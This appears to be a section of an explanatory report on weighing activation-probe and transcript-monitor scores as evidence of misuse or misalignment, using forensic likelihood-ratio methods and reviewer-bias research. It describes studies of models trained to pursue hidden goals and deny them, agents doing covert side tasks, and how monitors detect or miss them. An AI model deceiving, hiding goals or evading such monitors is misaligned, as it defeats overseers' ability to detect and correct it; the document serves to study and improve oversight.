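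Suppose the transcript monitor's scores in the example are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 on harmless conversations and 2 on misuse. A score of 2.5 then has an LR of 20 by itself. The correct weights depend on how strongly the two monitors' scores correlate within each group.

| Correlation within each group | Weight on the probe | Weight on the transcript monitor | Joint LR for scores of 3 and 2.5 | Probability of misuse |
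|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1,808 | 15.3% |
| 0.3 | 2.64 | 1.21 | 320 | 3.1% |
| 0.5 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 148 | 1.5% |
| 0.67 | 3.00 | 0 | 90 | 0.9% |

Even a modest correlation of 0.3 reduces the joint likelihood ratio by more than four-fifths. At a correlation of two-thirds, the transcript monitor's score is a noisy copy of the probe's, so the formula gives it no weight.

Ghatpande and colleagues fused seven systems for judging whether two Japanese blog posts had the same author. The best single system had a log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr) of 0.388, and the best combination reduced it to 0.325. But among the five systems that counted features such as pairs of characters, the best combination used only three, and adding the other two made the result very slightly worse. Hughes, Harrison and colleagues (2017) gained little from fusing two kinds of voice measurement, because both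 captured essentially the same information about the speaker. *Front-end approaches to the issue of correlations in forensic speaker comparison* compared ways of combining speech features and found that both systems that allowed for correlations outperformed one that treated the features as independent.

*The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013), a software package for fusing scores, can also add terms for the quality of each recording. A probe developer could similarly add terms for the length or language of a conversation.

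Fusion doesn't remove the limit that the data place on large LRs. If an operator's harmless cases support LRs only up to 300, the operator should not multiply LRs of 90 and 20 and report 1,800, even though both are below the limit. An operator with no cases scored by both monitors should decide in advance which monitor's LR to use, and list the other monitor's result without a number.

### The information ceiling

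More basically, a probe overlaps with the transcript because the model computes its activations from its input. Gao turns this into a short proof. Let O be everything visible when the probe gives its score, and let A be the activations. For a fixed model, A = f(O), where f is the calculation the model performs. O therefore determines A whether H1 or H2 is true, so LR(A given O) is 1. Any rule that uses the activations could be rewritten to use the visible record instead, so a probe adds nothing to a complete record if analysis is unlimited.

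Real observers have limited time and ability, so they can learn from being told something that already follows from what they see. For example, a long number determines its prime factors, but most people who see the number would still learn something from being told them. We therefore need experiments to find out whether a probe helps a particular observer. In Gao's tests, adding activations to the visible information changed the detection rate by the amounts below, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

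| Dataset | What the visible-information monitor used | Gain at a 5% false-alarm budget | Gain at a 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | Word statistics | 26.5 points (15.3 to 42.7) | 7.6 points (−1.9 to 22.1) |
| Refusals (LASR) | Word statistics and a larger model's forecasts | 10.6 points (7.5 to 13.9) | 4.1 points (1.2 to 6.9) |
| Planted instructions (AgentDojo) | The same, plus details of the tools | −2.6 points (−7.9 to 0) | 0 |

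The largest gain was over the weakest comparison, a monitor that only counted words, so a capable language model might have achieved much of the same gain without activations. On AgentDojo, activations brought no gain at either budget. A developer claiming that a probe adds to a transcript monitor should measure the gain over the monitor that reviewers actually have.

The proof also assumes that the record is complete and the model is known. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on agents that pursued a hidden side task while doing ordinary work. It compared the probes with text monitors that received the agents' actions but not their reasoning or system prompts. For the largest Qwen model, at a 1% FPR, the best probe's detection rate on steps after the start of a side task was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than the Kimi K3 text monitor's. Some of that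 advantage may come from the information the text monitor lacked.

Their other tests concerned statements that are lies from one model and honest from another. The tests used versions of a single model that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Two versions denied having a particular goal that only one of them had, and a probe separated the true denials from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.995. Analyzing the text of one such denial could not do that, because the difference lies in the models' training, which the transcript does not contain. McKenzie and colleagues had left open whether internal access offers anything beyond savings in computation, and this result suggests that it can.

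Comparing the probabilities that the model itself gave to admitting and denying a lie worked about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 across eight models, against 0.908 for the probe. One of the eight models promoted a fictional cloud provider, but only to enterprise customers. At a 2% false positive rate, the probe detected 94% of its false denials to those customers but only 2% of the same denials to free customers. A low score in one setting is therefore poor evidence that a model has no hidden goal in another. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it talks to free customers.

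### What the reviewer sees first

People often miss the overlap between a machine's output and their own reading. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI system's probabilities and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against the pooled opinion of five specialists, but seeing its output did not improve their average performance. Their answers best fitted a model in which they gave the AI too little weight and treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI had not used, did improve their performance. For a misuse reviewer, the closest equivalent to the clinical history is the account's history.

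Seeing the score first can make the overlap worse by changing how the reviewer reads the transcript. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review in which 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines found confirmation bias. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) tested the effect of a machine's score directly by showing 149 members of the public a robber's photograph and three candidate faces, with confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84 assigned at random. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave the face labelled 98 an average similarity rating of 4.21, compared with 3.20 for the face labelled 84.

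The scores did not affect which face people picked as the robber's. In a second task, a claim that one man, chosen at random, had committed similar crimes did affect the choice, and 51% of those who picked anyone picked him. The two tasks showed faces of different races, so the experiment can't establish that stories bias people more than numbers do. But a machine's ranking can influence professionals. Stewart and Kukucka describe an earlier study in which researchers shuffled the results of fingerprint database searches. Examiners more often declared a match with the print at the top, whether or not it was the right one.

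Dror (2025) explains in *Biased and Biasing* that several independent findings rarely all err in the same direction, but they can easily do so when one finding influences the next. Suppose a reviewer who has not seen the probe's score would judge a transcript 5 times as probable under misuse as under no misuse, but would say 20 times after seeing the score. Multiplying the second judgment by the probe score's likelihood ratio of 90 gives 1,800 instead of 450, which is 4 times too high because it counts the score twice.

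Forensic scientists try to prevent this by revealing case information in stages, a practice called linear sequential unmasking. Examiners first record what they find in the evidence itself. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version that puts the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information first. Stewart and Kukucka suggest hiding a machine's scores altogether, or revealing them only after the user has recorded a decision and then documenting any later change.

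Applied to a misuse queue, the practice might look like this:

1. The software selects conversations by score, adds some with known answers, and shuffles them without displaying any scores.
2. The reviewer reads the transcript and records whether it meets H1, and which passages show this.
3. The software reveals the account's history, followed by the probe's score and LR.
4. The reviewer records a final assessment, and the log keeps both versions with the reason for any change.
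5. Before any serious action, a second reviewer reads the transcript without knowing the first result, a safeguard that was missing in the Mayfield case.

Staged disclosure makes a change of mind visible but may not prevent it. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, participants judged how people with a single gunshot wound had died. Even those who saw the autopsy findings first changed their conclusions to fit the circumstances they learned about later. The autopsies revealed little in these cases, so relying on the circumstances may sometimes have been reasonable. *Decision-making at the crime scene* adds that it is still unclear how investigators could use the method at a scene. The method is easier to use in a review queue, because software controls what appears on the screen.

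Even if a reviewer reads the transcript before seeing the probe's score, their assessment isn't independent of the score, because both depend on the same text. To combine them properly, an operator would collect reviewers' first assessments on labelled conversations and fuse them with the probe's scores, as they would a second monitor's scores.

### Will decision-makers accept evidence from internals?

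The hypotheses so far have mostly concerned a single conversation. A probe score may also be used as evidence for a much larger claim, that a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Ryan Greenblatt argued in *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (Redwood Research, 2025) that evidence from a model's internals alone is unlikely to persuade decision-makers to take a costly step such as withdrawing the model.

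He imagines a method that honestly reports what a model knows and warns that a proposed action would have terrible consequences that are unlikely to be accidental. If nobody can understand how the action would cause them, even after an explanation, he doubts that the warning would move the people in charge, however well supported the method was. He has the same doubt about a deception probe that fires more when researchers give a model a fake opportunity to escape. In his view, convincing evidence must rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand. Evidence of malign internal reasoning could be enough if that reasoning also predicted what the model did.

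Greenblatt still sees several uses for internals. Researchers can use them to find an input on which the model visibly misbehaves, to support one interpretation of bad behaviour over another, and to test fixes. Internals can also trigger commitments a company has already made.

Readers who replied to the post challenged him on several points:

- A probe alarm is usually the start of an investigation, which can then produce behavioural evidence or reveal a false alarm.
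- Doctors act on recordings of brain activity in patients with no outward symptoms, because past cases have linked certain patterns to illness. A probe with a similar record might earn similar trust.
- The argument relies on intuition about what people will find convincing. Greenblatt accepted that he should have argued this more fully.
- Plain misbehaviour by AI systems often provokes little response either, so behavioural evidence may have less of an advantage than he supposes.

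The first reply is persuasive for a hazard that shows in behaviour, but less so for a goal that the model conceals. Even a concealed goal may leave traces across many conversations. For example, the FAR.AI team trained a model to use the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics and to deny doing so. Questioning the model didn't reveal the habit, but anyone who compared enough of its physics answers could have noticed it.

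The medical comparison is helpful mainly because it shows that researchers lack confirmed cases. Doctors have many patients whose diagnosis was later confirmed, but researchers know of few misaligned models other than those they trained to be misaligned. They therefore cannot yet validate an LR for the hypothesis "this model is misaligned". Greenblatt's claim is about persuasion, and strong evidence can fail to persuade. For now, though, the evidence is also too limited for a decision-maker to rely on a probe score alone.

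### Where to look and what to conclude

Forensic scientists distinguish between using a finding to generate leads (investigative use) and weighing it as evidence for or against a hypothesis (evaluative use). McKenzie and colleagues recommend probes for investigative use, as a filter that takes little compute and passes cases on for closer analysis. A mistaken lead wastes some reading time, which is less serious than a customer losing their account because of a mistaken conclusion.

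| Use of the score | What the score needs | Corroboration |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which conversations to read | Better ranking than the alternatives within the review budget | None before reading |
| Supporting a finding about one conversation | A validated LR for the same H1 and H2 | Passages that meet H1, which a reviewer identified before seeing the score |
| Suspending an account | The same | A second blind reading, and evidence from outside the conversation |
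| Concluding that a model is misaligned | An LR validated on models whose goals are known | Harmful behaviour that people can understand and reproduce |

Corroborating evidence is weaker when someone has searched hard for it. Greenblatt warns that enough optimisation could probably make any model look misaligned. Researchers who use a probe to find a damning input should therefore report how many inputs they tried, and run the same search on a model they have no reason to suspect. Evidence is also weaker when an investigator finds it by reading a year of an account's history until something looks odd.

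When H1 describes a request in the transcript, a careful reading of the transcript largely replaces the score. Suppose reviewers miss 10% of misuse and correctly clear 95% of harmless conversations. A reviewer's finding of no misuse then has an LR of 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11. If the reviewer's errors are independent of the probe's, a score of 3 and this finding have a joint LR of about 9.5, and the finding lowers the probability of misuse from 0.9% to about 0.1%. The operator should close the case but keep the score on file in case reviewers and the probe repeatedly disagree about the same kind of request.
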